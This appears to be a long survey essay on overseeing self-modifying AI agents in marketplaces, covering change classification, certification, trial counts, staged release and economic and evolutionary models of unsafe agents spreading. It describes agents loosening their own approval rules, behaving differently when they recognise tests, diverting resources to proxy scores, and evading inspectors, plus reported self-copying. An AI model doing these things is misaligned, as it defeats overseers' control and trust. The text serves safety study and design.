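| Trusted sources | A seller's web page saved as a lasting rule | Record the source and review it before costly actions |
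| Safeguards | A looser rule on when to ask the owner | Block the change unless it comes from outside the agent |

The size of a change is a poor guide to its class. Friday's edit added a few words to one sentence, but it belongs in both the first and last rows, so the stricter of the two responses should apply. The fourth row can apply even when none of the agent's files have changed, because an agent that moves from comparing prices to making payments becomes more dangerous.

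Software that sorts changes by their descriptions will make mistakes, especially if the agent writes the descriptions. It is safer to sort changes by what the changed part can technically access. A sign that the sorting has failed is an action that no logged change should have made possible, such as a $180 purchase by an agent whose recent changes were all classified as notes about preferences.

Zhang and Zhang also propose a ceiling on what the agent may do. The agent can gain more freedom below the ceiling by performing well, but only the owner can raise the ceiling. If the household had set a $50 limit with its bank on what the agent could spend without approval, Friday's edit would have changed only the agent's notes. The drawback is that a ceiling low enough to give much protection also interrupts useful work.

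### When a changed agent should lose its certificate

A marketplace can't read an agent's memory, so it may rely on a certificate showing that somebody has tested the agent. The simplest rule is to cancel the certificate after any change, so that it never covers an untested version of the agent. But under this rule, an agent that saves a note every day would lose its certificate within a day.

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, ties the certificate to the agent's model and tools. If either changes, the agent loses access until a person or organisation authorises it again. Verification takes 97 microseconds. A slower version, which takes 13.8 milliseconds, lets the agent prove that it meets a requirement without revealing its full list of tools. But changes to memory leave the certificate valid. In the household's week, Wednesday's script would have invalidated the certificate,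 but Monday's lesson and Friday's new spending rule would not have. Since memory alone made agents less safe in several experiments, this rule is too narrow for agents that learn from their work.

A partial lapse works better, in which the agent loses only the parts of its certificate that the change could affect. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) considers a trading agent that practises with simulated money and learns a new way to place orders. The earlier tests are still an accurate record of the old version, but they don't cover the new skill. The agent could therefore go on analysing markets and running simulations, while a person approves each live trade until somebody has tested the new version.

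Marketplaces could treat reputation similarly. Good reviews for fast delivery are mostly about the seller and can carry over when the seller's agent changes, but good reviews for honest answers are about the version that gave them. Bad reviews should stay with the agent's whole lineage, or an owner could erase them by making a trivial change to the agent. A new copy of a well-rated agent should not start with the full rating, for the same reason it should not start with the full budget.

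Certificates also need an expiry date. A certificate that nobody renews creates false confidence, because the agents or their surroundings may have changed. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) makes this argument about the narrower problem of whether agents still use words in the same way, and proposes scheduled checks on fresh samples, more often where updates are frequent. The argument applies equally to safety.

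### How many trials one change needs

Testers run the changed agent in a sandbox, a closed copy of its surroundings with no access to real money or accounts. They should also run the unchanged agent on the same tasks to see what the change did. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that develops its own software. Its changes are fingerprinted before and after review to guard against installing a different change from the one approved.

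The number of trials depends on how rare a failure has to be. If an agent fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 1,000, testers need enough trials that an agent with exactly that failure rate would pass only 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

That gives the usual figure of about 3,000 trials without a failure. Zhou rearranges the same relationship to decide how many times to replay an agent's work when checking that the agent runs the model it claims to run. Roughly, n trials without a failure put the failure rate below 3/n, so a limit of 1 in 100 takes 300 trials and a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000.

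This test can reject good agents. An agent that fails an average of once in 10,000 tasks, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials and being rejected. Testers could instead allow one failure and run about 4,740 trials, which gives the same confidence and cuts the chance of rejecting that agent to 8%.

An agent can also easily pass this test by trying repeatedly. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks has a 5% chance of passing, so if it submits slightly different versions of itself, each no better than the last, it has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. Testers should therefore count attempts and require more evidence for each new one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) does this by limiting the total risk of a wrong approval and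 having each test use up part of that limit.

Stricter acceptance rules also reject some good changes. In experiments reported in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards cut the rate of harmful accepted changes from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. An owner who notices only the missed improvements will be tempted to switch off the safeguards.

### Reducing 300 million trials a day

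If 100,000 agents each change once a day and every change needs 3,000 trials, testers must run 300 million trials a day. At one minute per trial, that would keep about 208,000 test agents running around the clock, more than twice the number of agents being tested.

Sorting the changes removes most of this work, and sharing results among identical changes removes much of the rest. The numbers in this example are invented, but the proportions are plausible for a population of agents whose changes are mostly saved notes.

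| Kind of change | Changes a day | Distinct changes to test | Trials for each | Total trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes about preferences | 90,000 | 90,000 | 10 | 900,000 |
| Tools and procedures | 9,000 | 600 | 3,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Spending rules, permissions and learning routines | 1,000 | 200 | 30,000 | 6,000,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 90,800 | | 8,700,000 |

The total is about 3% of the original load, even though the most dangerous changes now get ten times as many trials. About 6,000 test agents could do the work.

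The saving in each row has a drawback. Ten trials provide little evidence about a note. If the note makes the agent fail one time in ten, the agent will still pass all ten trials 35% of the time. Notes can be tested this lightly only if something outside the agent, such as the spending ceiling, limits the damage.

Two agents may hold the same script but use it differently because their memories differ, so a test result from one may not apply to the other. To account for this, each of the 800 shared items could be tested in five typical agents, which would raise the total to about 40 million trials, still only 13% of the original number. Widely copied items should get more trials than rare ones, because a wrong approval now reaches every agent that holds the item.

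Fingerprints make it possible to share test results without reading anybody's files. Even an owner's encrypted machine could report the fingerprint of a new script and receive the test result for it. This works only for exact copies, since one extra space produces a different fingerprint.

### Why the baseline has to stay fixed

An agent can pass every test and still become unsafe if testers compare each version only with the one before. Suppose an agent handles 95% of test cases safely, and each change lowers that by half a percentage point. With 3,000 trials for each version, the difference between two scores typically varies by about 0.6 points by chance, so testers would have no reason to object to any single change. After 100 changes, the agent handles only 45% of cases safely.

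Comparing each version with a fixed baseline reveals the decline early. By the fourth change the gap is two points, more than three times the random variation, and by the tenth it is five points. The test is no more sensitive than before, but each comparison now measures the total loss since the baseline.

Feng and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated approval rules for medical software that updates itself. They measured how often the software detected a disease and how often it correctly cleared healthy patients. Each new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from version to version. A rule that compared each version only with the last approved one let both measures decline substantially. Rules that compared it with every earlier approved version limited the decline.

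However, a fixed baseline can miss later declines. In the second simulation, the software improved for 15 rounds and then alternately got worse and better. The rule that compared new versions only with the original did worst, because software that had improved a great deal could lose nearly all its gains and still beat the original. An overseer should therefore check that each new version is at least as good as the original, and also compare it with the best version approved so far. The simulations assumed a stable patient population, and an agent's marketplace will change more.

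The test must stay the same as well. Gong and colleagues measure the change in risk between two versions with the same judge and the same environment. If S₀ is the baseline, Sₜ the current version and r the measured risk, the drift so far is

D = r(Sₜ; J, E) − r(S₀; J, E)

with J for the judge and E for the environment. If the judge has become more lenient, a less safe agent may get a better score. To find out, testers can give saved versions of the agent to the old judge and the new one and see whether the scores differ.

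A test that never changes will miss new kinds of failure. When testers add a case, they should also run it on the baseline, because a newly noticed failure may have been there from the start.

### Releasing to a few users and keeping the old version

A change that passes in the sandbox can still fail with real customers. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with few agents and a limited set of actions, then adding more as the controls prove reliable. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) applies a similar idea within a single agent, whose new rules stay provisional until a replay of past work or a trial on new work supports them.

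Suppose 5,000 agents would each use the price script 20 times a day. If 50 of them get it first, they produce 3,000 real uses in three days. A script that fails once in 100 uses would cause about 30 failures in those three days, compared with about 1,000 on the first day if all 5,000 agents got it at once. The other 4,950 agents have to wait three days, or longer if the failures take time to appear. For example, if the script overstates past prices, nobody might notice until somebody checks a bill.

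Volunteers may be more careful than most owners, or use their agents for different things, so trying a change first on a random group of users gives better evidence. Even a good sample of 50 will miss problems that arise only when thousands of agents act at once.

Before the release, the overseer saves the old version where the agent can't alter it. The copy has to include memory, tools and workflow as well as the model, or the restored agent will combine old and new parts that nobody has tested together. Frequent copies are practical mainly for agents whose model stays fixed, because text and scripts take little space, while a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. *Ouroboros* describes health checks before a new version goes live and an automatic return to the old one after a crash.

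*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) points out that returning an agent to an earlier version reverses only the effects that its recovery system covers. If the agent had bought a coffee machine for a household, the household would still own it. The restored agent also needs a new entry in the lineage record and a budget that excludes the money its predecessor has already spent.

### What no check can decide in advance

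Testing only samples an agent's behaviour. A proof that a change is safe would be better, but Rice's theorem (1951) rules out a general method for finding one. No procedure can correctly answer, for every program, a yes-or-no question about what the program does, such as whether it ever makes a forbidden payment, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

No checker can predict for every program whether it will make a forbidden payment. For any calculation, someone could write a program that carries it out and then makes the payment, so the payment happens only if the calculation finishes. A checker that could always predict the payment could therefore also predict whether any calculation will finish, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do that.

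*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers above two for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. Nobody can certify this program as safe, because nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture that no such number exists. Tests of up to a million steps found no violation. An overseer who watches for long enough will catch any program that breaks a prohibition, but cannot clear every safe program by watching, however long they continue.

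Watching a program's first steps can show whether it is unsafe, unless it was written to defeat the checker. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million short random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, watching the first eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, but watching 128 steps missed none at any length. Programs written to defeat a particular checker ran a copy of it on themselves and did the opposite of what it predicted. The only checker that caught all of these ran each program for the full time limit, and every faster checker failed.

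*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes that the theorem covers what programs do, and that questions about how they are written can have definite answers. A checker can always tell whether a script contains a payment command or whether an edited spending limit is still below $50, so restricted kinds of change can be verified. The eBPF checker in the Linux operating system lets small programs run in the system's core only if it can prove them safe, so it rejects some safe ones. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) shows that systems built only from proven parts, combined in proven ways, keep the proven property. An agent could also submit a proof with its change, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

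These methods work better for scripts and settings than for notes, which affect behaviour only through a neural network. Melo and colleagues observe that a network that runs for a fixed number of steps always finishes, so in principle somebody could test it on every possible input. This is impractical because even a 300-bit input, fewer than 40 characters of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

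Blocking a forbidden action is often easier than predicting it. A payment service that refuses any charge above $50 without the owner's approval enforces the limit regardless of the agent's code. Rules are also easier to verify if they require a visible step. A finite record is enough to confirm that an agent ran a security scan before its first payment, but not that it will never overspend.

### Agents that recognise a test

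The calculation behind the 3,000 trials depends on an agent behaving in tests as it does at work. Gong and colleagues warn that AI systems may act differently when they expect an evaluation or further training. If an agent does so, 3,000 clean trials put a limit only on its failure rate in tests, and more trials of the same kind would not show how often it fails with customers.

Testers can make tests harder to distinguish from real work by using recent real tasks and keeping some tests secret. They should also run each test on a copy of the agent and then delete the copy, so that nothing about the test enters the agent's memory. This matters more for a self-modifying agent than for a fixed one, because anything it remembers about one test can affect its behaviour in the next.

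The release to a few users is a further check. If a new version had no failures in 3,000 trials but 12 in its first 3,000 real tasks, chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, 12 or more failures would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 sets of 3,000 tasks. The agent may have recognised the test, or the test may have left out a common situation. Either way, the overseer should withdraw the approval before looking for the cause.

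This comparison works only if somebody notices the failures at work, and an agent that recognises tests might also recognise when people are watching it closely. The payment service's limit still holds, because it does not depend on predicting what the agent will do.

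## Economic models of whether markets favour unsafe agents

A population of agents can become more dangerous even if every agent stays as testers approved it, if owners buy or copy the less safe ones more often. Suppose two variants of a shopping agent share a market. In each round, perhaps a week of trading, a safe agent has a 0.1% chance of causing harm and an unsafe one has a 2% chance. The unsafe variant starts as 1% of the population, and its numbers grow 5% faster per round than the safe one's because it skips a check and so gets more discounts.

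At the start there is one unsafe agent for every 99 safe ones, and this ratio rises by 5% each round. After n rounds it is

unsafe / safe = 1.05ⁿ / 99

The two variants are equally common once 1.05ⁿ reaches 99, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94 rounds. By then the average chance of harm has risen from about 0.12% to 1.05%, though no agent has changed. Most of the increase comes after round 47, when the unsafe variant is still only 9% of the population and the average is 0.27%.

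Punishing harm may not be enough to stop this. If the platform operator removed every agent as soon as it caused harm, the unsafe variant would lose 2% of its members per round and the safe one 0.1%. That would cut the unsafe variant's growth advantage from 5% to 3%, and it would reach half the population after 155 rounds instead of 94. To stop the spread, the operator would have to remove nearly 5% of the unsafe agents every round, more than twice the 2% that cause harm.

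The whole calculation depends on the assumed 5% advantage. Economic models give reasons why a market might create or remove such an advantage.

### Machines that make more machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which AI helps produce more AI. Each firm runs one machine, which consists of hardware and software. The firm decides how much electricity to buy, and the software determines how the machine's output is divided between new machines and consumer goods. A machine of type h first makes h new machines, each with a copy of its own software, and then turns any remaining output into consumer goods.

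A machine lasts one round, so the economy needs each one to replace itself exactly once, which makes h = 1 the efficient type. A machine with a higher h makes too many copies and too few goods. Ely and Szentes call an equilibrium stable if a few machines with altered software, perhaps from a copying error, cannot multiply faster than the rest.

Prices can contain such an error, as an invented example shows. Each firm's electricity yields three units of output. An efficient machine makes one new machine and two units of goods. The new machine and each unit of goods are worth 1, so the firm takes in 3. It pays 1 for its own machine and 2 for electricity, and breaks even, as firms do when anyone can enter the market. A machine with h = 1.5 uses the same electricity to make 1.5 machines and 1.5 units of goods. If buyers cannot tell it from the others, the number of machines in its line grows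 by 50% per round.

Under perfect transparency, every type of machine can have its own price. Suppose the price of over-copying machines falls to zero. A firm that owns one can earn only 1.5 from its goods, which does not cover an electricity bill of 2. The firm therefore leaves the machine switched off, and the line dies out. Even with a machine of h = 1.01, the firm would earn only 1.99 and would still leave it off.

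Transparency alone is not enough, though, because buyers have to act on what they can see. Ely and Szentes also find an equilibrium in which buyers can distinguish all the types and still pay 1 for each. Firms then have no reason to cut the power to an over-copying machine, so it spreads.

At the opposite extreme, nobody can see anything about the software. All machines sell at one price and receive the same electricity, so any type above h = 1 invades the efficient economy. In the only stable outcome, machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

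### Why small deviations escape the price penalty

In the most realistic, intermediate case, buyers see a noisy reading of how many machines a seller's machine produced, equal to the true number plus a random error between −a and a. An efficient machine can produce any reading up to 1 + a, so buyers pay the full price for every machine with a reading in that range. They can identify an over-copying machine only if its reading is higher than 1 + a.

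Ely and Szentes then take the harshest case for the over-copying machine, in which the market destroys all its offspring whenever the reading gives it away. Its line grows per round by a factor of at least

R = h × (probability that the reading is at most 1 + a)

Suppose the error is at most 0.1 either way and large errors are rarer than small ones, with a probability that falls in a straight line to zero at the limit. The formula gives these results:

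| Extra copies made | Chance of detection | Growth of the line per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | +0.095% |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.495% |
| 2% | 2% | −0.04% |
| 5% | 12.5% | −8.1% |

A machine that makes 1% too many copies spreads, even though one that makes 5% too many dies out. Halving the deviation halves the advantage in copying but cuts the chance of detection to a quarter, so a small enough deviation always spreads. More accurate readings only make the successful deviations smaller. Ely and Szentes conclude that with any imperfection in transparency, the efficient economy is unstable and the only stable one leaves people with nothing.

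### How far to believe the zero

This conclusion depends on the proof's assumption that errors become vanishingly rare near the limit. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 is equally likely, a machine that makes 1% too many copies has a 5% chance of detection, and its line shrinks by about 4% per round. With equally likely errors between −a and a, no over-copying machine can spread as long as a is at most 0.5 and the market destroys every machine it detects. Real measurement errors often tail off gradually, so the theorem covers many plausible cases, but not every imperfect signal.

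It also leaves out how quickly a deviation spreads. An economy can be mathematically unstable and still give an overseer decades to respond. In the table's example, the fastest-growing deviation gains about 0.5% per round and would need about 930 rounds to go from 1% of the machines to half. If the readings were ten times as accurate, it would need about 92,000 rounds.

Buyers in the model judge each machine by a single reading. An overseer with a lineage record could pool the readings of all machines that carry the same software. In the example, about 150 readings would reduce the typical error in the average to a third of a percentage point, small enough for a 1% deviation to stand out. As a line of software spreads, it supplies more readings and becomes easier to catch.

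The model's strongest assumptions are about what people can do. They can switch machines off but cannot replace the software, whereas a real buyer could wipe a machine and install a tested version. In the final state, people also keep supplying all their electricity at a price of zero to firms that make nothing for them, though somebody would surely stop before then. The model is therefore unconvincing as a forecast of zero consumption, but it shows a real weakness in markets that punish only what clearly looks abnormal. In such markets, the agents most likely to spread are slightly worse than the approved ones and hard to tell apart from them.

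### Prices that discourage agents from diverting resources

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) studies how market prices affect an agent whose objective is already partly wrong. Pinter keeps the agents' objectives fixed, so selection cannot act on them, because selection needs a population whose make-up can change. Ely and Szentes do let selection act on objectives, as does Chassang in a farming game.

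In the model, a firm gives an agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent can use it for productive work or divert some to an unauthorised task that raises a proxy score, meaning a measure of apparent success that the owner does not value. A coding agent might spend the capacity on passing its evaluations without delivering the software that the firm wanted. The agent maximises

m × profit + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

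where b is the diverted capacity and ψ (psi) is the weight on the proxy score. The constant b₀ sets how quickly further diversion stops paying. The remaining term, m, is the share of profit that the firm can expect to keep after allowing for a disaster that hits all firms at once.

Falling wages limit how much computing agents divert from useful work. If agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful computing for their staff to work with, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful computing more profitable. Because profit is part of the agent's objective, the agent then shifts some capacity back to useful work. Price changes would not have this effect on an agent whose objective left out profit.

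A misaligned objective may do no harm. In Pinter's main example, nobody diverts anything if ψ is below about 0.017, because the lost profit would outweigh the gain in score.

Shared risk, by contrast, encourages diversion. Pinter assumes that the chance of a common disaster rises with the total capacity X that agents divert; in the example, this chance is 1 − e^(−5X). A disaster destroys income but leaves the proxy score intact, since an agent keeps its credit for passing a test even if the firm later loses the revenue. As other agents divert more, any firm can expect to keep less profit, so diversion becomes more attractive.

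With ψ = 0.023, these forces produce two self-sustaining outcomes. In one, agents divert about 3% of capacity, the chance of disaster is 14%, and firms can expect to keep 86% of their profits. In the other, agents divert 87%, disaster is almost certain, and firms can expect to keep about 2%. Diversion stays below 100% because useful computing becomes so scarce and valuable that agents stop diverting more.

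The outcome depends on what the agents expect. Solving Pinter's equations for other starting points shows that agents who expect 20% diversion would choose about 17%, and those who expect 50% would choose about 56%. If they keep revising their expectations this way, the first group moves towards 3% and the second towards 87%. The dividing line is a third, unstable equilibrium at about 35%. The low outcome is also fragile, because it disappears if ψ rises by about 18%.

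The parameters in this example are extreme, since a disaster destroys 99% of output. To find more plausible ones, Pinter asked four language models to assess 10,000 imaginary software firms over a year. Each model did this three times, estimating how much agents would divert without shared risk, how likely a disaster would be if they diverted 10%, and how much income would survive it. Each of the 12 sets of central estimates led to a single equilibrium, with diversion between 1% and 6.6% and a chance of disaster between 0.1% and 1.3%. Shared risk added at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

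That is weak evidence that the danger is small. As Pinter points out, the low diversion is largely an input, because the language models supplied it. Two of the 36 further scenarios the language models proposed gave chances of disaster of about 68% and 83%. Pinter could also produce multiple equilibria by combining values from one model's stated ranges. Nobody has yet estimated the parameters from how real agents use their capacity.

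The model does make a stronger case that private owners will install too much capacity, because each ignores the resulting increase in everyone else's risk. In one example, the market installs 1 unit of capacity where 0.86 would be best for people. With two industries the result can reverse, because expanding one can make useful work in the other more valuable. The effect of a charge on capacity therefore depends on which industry pays it.

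Concentrated control of agents can also raise or lower diversion. A company that controls agents at many firms has a reason to limit diversion, since a disaster would hurt all its clients, but it also has a reason to allow more, since diversion lowers the wages those clients pay.

### Bred by people or evolving in the wild

Biologists and philosophers have argued about selection among AI systems in more general terms. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between companies would create selection pressure on AI systems, and that natural selection would give them drives to preserve themselves, dominate and accumulate resources. Boudry and Friederich respond to his argument in *The Selfish Machine*.

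The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels developed the argument in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. In their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think current methods are bringing AI closer to evolving in the wild, but they do not claim that it already does.

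Boudry and Friederich reply that AI is like a domesticated species, because developers, customers and regulators want obedient and helpful systems and decide which ones to keep. They argue that the more people direct this process with foresight, the less it resembles natural selection and the less reason there is to expect selfish traits. They accept that AI systems which reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

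Müller and colleagues see two weaknesses in the comparison with farm animals. First, breeding cattle for traits such as milk yield has little effect on whether people can control them, but selecting AI for intelligence could eventually undermine control. Second, no single breeder controls how freely available models are selected. Users, hobbyists and competitors all copy and alter them, and a platform may favour versions that hold attention or evade its filters.

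Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that thousands of separate owners also bred dogs, and their different tastes produced many kinds instead of one dangerous kind. Chess programs have become far stronger than any person without becoming harder to control. Boudry compares an AI bred to be addictive to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed for profit. The harm is real in both cases, but it comes from human intentions.

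The exception illustrated by the cigarette example covers most of what matters for a marketplace. The owners in the opening calculation are breeders who, by choosing the agent that finds more discounts, also select for the missing check, which they may never notice. Domestication protects people from traits that the chooser can see and has a reason to dislike, but it protects them much less when the harm is rare or falls on a stranger.

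Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI can judge only its behaviour, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. Müller and colleagues also cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. Those systems did not evolve this ability, but it removes one obstacle to reproduction outside human control.

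The evolutionary argument also implies that imperfect control favours the agents that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose inspectors catch and remove 10% of one unsafe variant in each round but only 2% of a better-hidden one, and both would otherwise grow 5% faster than safe agents. Relative to uninspected safe agents, the easily caught variant shrinks by 5.5% per round, while the hidden one grows by 2.9%. Reported violations could fall for some time while the remaining unsafe agents became harder to find. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. That is plausible, but it assumes that defenders keep finding new variants.

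### Competition that serves the user

Competition can also make up for bad objectives. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a user who consults several misaligned models can do nearly as well as with one perfectly aligned model. This holds if some weighted average of the models' objectives is close to the user's own, apart from a constant.

Their example is a doctor who consults diagnostic models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose, for illustration, that there are three companies with one drug each, and that each model's objective is the patient's benefit plus a bonus of 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. Each drug's bonus averages 0.1 across the three models, so the average objective ranks the drugs exactly as the doctor would, although no single model does.

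In their proof, Collina and colleagues consider what would happen if one company switched to a model that helped the doctor as much as possible. They assume that the outcome would be the same whichever company switched, which is true if one such model could teach the doctor the best treatment. In equilibrium, no company can gain by switching, so the weighted average of their payoffs cannot rise either. That average matches the doctor's own payoff, so the doctor cannot gain from the switch and must already be doing as well as with a perfectly aligned model.

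If the average is off by up to ε, the doctor loses at most 2ε. Suppose the doctor can also send the patient home without a drug. Competition offsets the companies' opposing interests in which drug is sold, but all three still gain from a prescription, so the average now favours prescribing something by 0.1. After adjusting for the constant, ε is 0.05, and the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.1.

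Experiments suggest that a combination of models can fit better than any one of them. In one experiment, a language model with a fixed prompt stood in for a person and judged 1,000 ethical scenarios, while 100 rewordings of the prompt stood in for imperfect AI systems. The best weighted combination matched the "person" substantially better than any single rewording did. This result is largely to be expected from the setup, since the answers from rewordings of a prompt tend to scatter around those from the original. A more informative test used real people's answers to opinion surveys, and the combination fit better there too.

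Another version of the theorem is closer to how people choose a personal agent. The user tries all the models, measures how well each would serve them on average, and then uses only the best. Competition to be the chosen model again gives the user nearly the benefit of a perfectly aligned model, but without the assumption about what the user could learn from one model.

Agents that modify themselves weaken this guarantee because the theorem assumes that providers commit to a fixed model before the user chooses. If an agent rewrites its instructions after the trial, the user no longer has the agent that won. The guarantee also weakens if the agents all drift in the same direction, because no weighted average can remove an error that every model makes in that direction. Zhao and colleagues found that memories of ordinary work made all seven models they tested less safe. Even when the theorem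 holds, it protects only the user. If the user wants a bargain and does not mind whether others are harmed, competition will supply agents that pursue the bargain with the same disregard for others.

### Facts that decide which model fits

These models describe different markets, and a real one may combine several of them. An overseer can look for the facts that separate them.

| Fact about the market | Where to look | Model that fits |
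|---|---|---|
| Agents start copies of themselves, and buyers see only noisy results | Records of who started each copy | Ely and Szentes |
| Agents' objectives include the owner's profit, and failures spread between firms | Developers' scoring rules; incident reports | Pinter |
| People choose which agents to keep, and can see the harm those agents do | Reasons for switching; complaints sorted by victim | Boudry and Friederich |
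| Users can compare agents with different biases, which then stay fixed | Trials on the same tasks; version histories | Collina and colleagues |

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes checking five properties to find out whether a system can evolve: whether it can start new instances; whether its memories, tools or instructions persist; whether something varies them; whether rewards or market performance select among the versions; and whether it can reach outside resources such as browsers and cloud computers. Muse and Dots have persistent memories, outside access and customers who can switch, but people normally start each new copy, which makes them closer to bred animals than to Ely and Szentes's machines. OpenClaw is closer to those machines because anyone can copy and alter it without a company's approval, though people still do much of the copying.

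Whether markets favour unsafe consumer agents depends a lot on who bears the harm. An owner who loses money on a bad purchase has a reason to change agents, provided they can see the loss. If the agent instead gets a discount by misleading a seller, its owner has no such reason, and the seller cannot choose the buyer's agent.

A platform operator could measure the advantage directly by comparing how fast each version spreads with how often it causes harm. In a market of 10,000 agents, the unsafe variant from the opening example would start with 100 members. One round would add about five, which could easily be chance, but after 20 rounds there would be about 260. Even that growth might have nothing to do with the missing check if, for example, the unsafe variant also came from a more popular company. A fair comparison needs two versions that differ only in that check, offered to similar owners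 at the same price.

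## Experiments with agents that compete and rewrite their own rules

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) compares two sets of market rules by running the same agents under each. The agents worked in groups of 20 and sold answers to arithmetic problems. They all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Each began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 per round for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined an agent 500 for a wrong answer, and the other charged one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) the agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a reworded copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors.

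At the start, a typical agent answered 37% of problems correctly and used about 309 tokens, so it could expect to lose similar amounts per round in the two markets, 215 units in the one with fines and 209 in the one with token charges. After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen to 94% in the market with fines and fallen to 10% in the market with token charges. Instructions such as "Silence is mandatory" had spread in the latter because they saved tokens, and the model makes more mistakes when it doesn't write out its working. The agents could not have planned this, because they had no memory or feedback and had not been told how the market paid them.

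Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced two randomly chosen agents each round. Accuracy in the control drifted up to 67%, perhaps because reworded instructions tend to call for more careful work. Compared with the control, accuracy was 27 percentage points higher with fines and 57 points lower with token charges. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every surviving agent descended from the same original agent. A lineage record would have shown this takeover even if nobody had checked any answers.

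### A farming economy with written principles

These agents did not interact, so a careful agent could not refuse to deal with a careless one. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) asks whether such refusals can keep a population safe. As in Ely and Szentes's model, agents that give more to people have less left for multiplying. Chassang goes further by removing all human control once the game begins.

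The game has 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops. A language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna in the main runs, makes each farm's decisions by consulting the farm's constitution, a list of at most ten written principles. Each of the 100 rounds has five steps:

1. Each farm chooses between two seeds. Some colours yield more than others, which a farm can learn only from experience, and rotten seeds yield nothing.
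2. Each barley farm meets a random hops farm. Each sees the other's principles, and they make beer only if both agree to trade.
3. Each farm decides how much of its beer to give to humans and invests the rest in expansion.
4. Each farm revises its constitution. A quarter of the time, it first replaces one principle with a new one based only on the latest round.
5. Forty farms close and 40 new ones open. The more a farm has invested, the better its chance of winning a new farm, which inherits its constitution.

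The constitution is a farm's only memory, so notes about good seeds compete with the commitment to humans for the same ten places.

Chassang compared four constitutions, starting every farm in a run with the same one. All four instructed farms to avoid rotten seeds and, at least when dealing with a partner committed to sharing, to give humans half the beer. The table shows averages over ten runs.

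| Starting constitution | Rule on partners | Share of beer given to humans | Beer given to humans | Total beer | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | None | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcer | Refuse anyone not committed to giving at least 40% | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | Also refuse anyone without a rule like this one | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
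| Pragmatic norm enforcer | Relax these rules when farms in general give little | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Norm enforcers gave a larger share than altruistic enforcers, but they refused so many trades that humans received almost the same amount of beer. Sharing declined in every version. In the last 20 rounds, farms that had started with any of the first three constitutions gave only about 6%. Many of these farms were still refusing trades, so enforcement kept reducing trade after most of the sharing it was meant to protect had ended.

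### Why altruism unravels

An altruist that gives away half its beer has half as much to invest as a selfish farm with the same harvest. If 40 of the 100 farms change hands each round, a single selfish farm's descendants would become the majority after about 15 rounds on average, even if no other farm changed its principles.

Refusing to trade with selfish farms removes this advantage, because a farm without a partner makes no beer. But a farm that shares can then stop checking its partners without losing anything, since the others look only at whether it shares. Once enough farms have stopped checking, selfish farms can find partners again. Adding a rule to trade only with farms that check their partners leaves the same weakness, because nobody enforces the new rule. Chassang proves that any finite list of such rules can unravel for the same reason, starting with the last rule.

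The norm enforcer avoids this with a rule that refers to itself. It refuses any partner that lacks the same rule, so a farm that drops any part of the constitution loses its trade with all the others. Suppose enforcers give a share s of their beer to humans, and selfish farms make up a fraction u of the population. Enforcers trade only with each other, which leaves selfish farms to trade among themselves. If every trade yields one unit of beer, the average investment is

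enforcer: (1 − s)(1 − u), selfish farm: u

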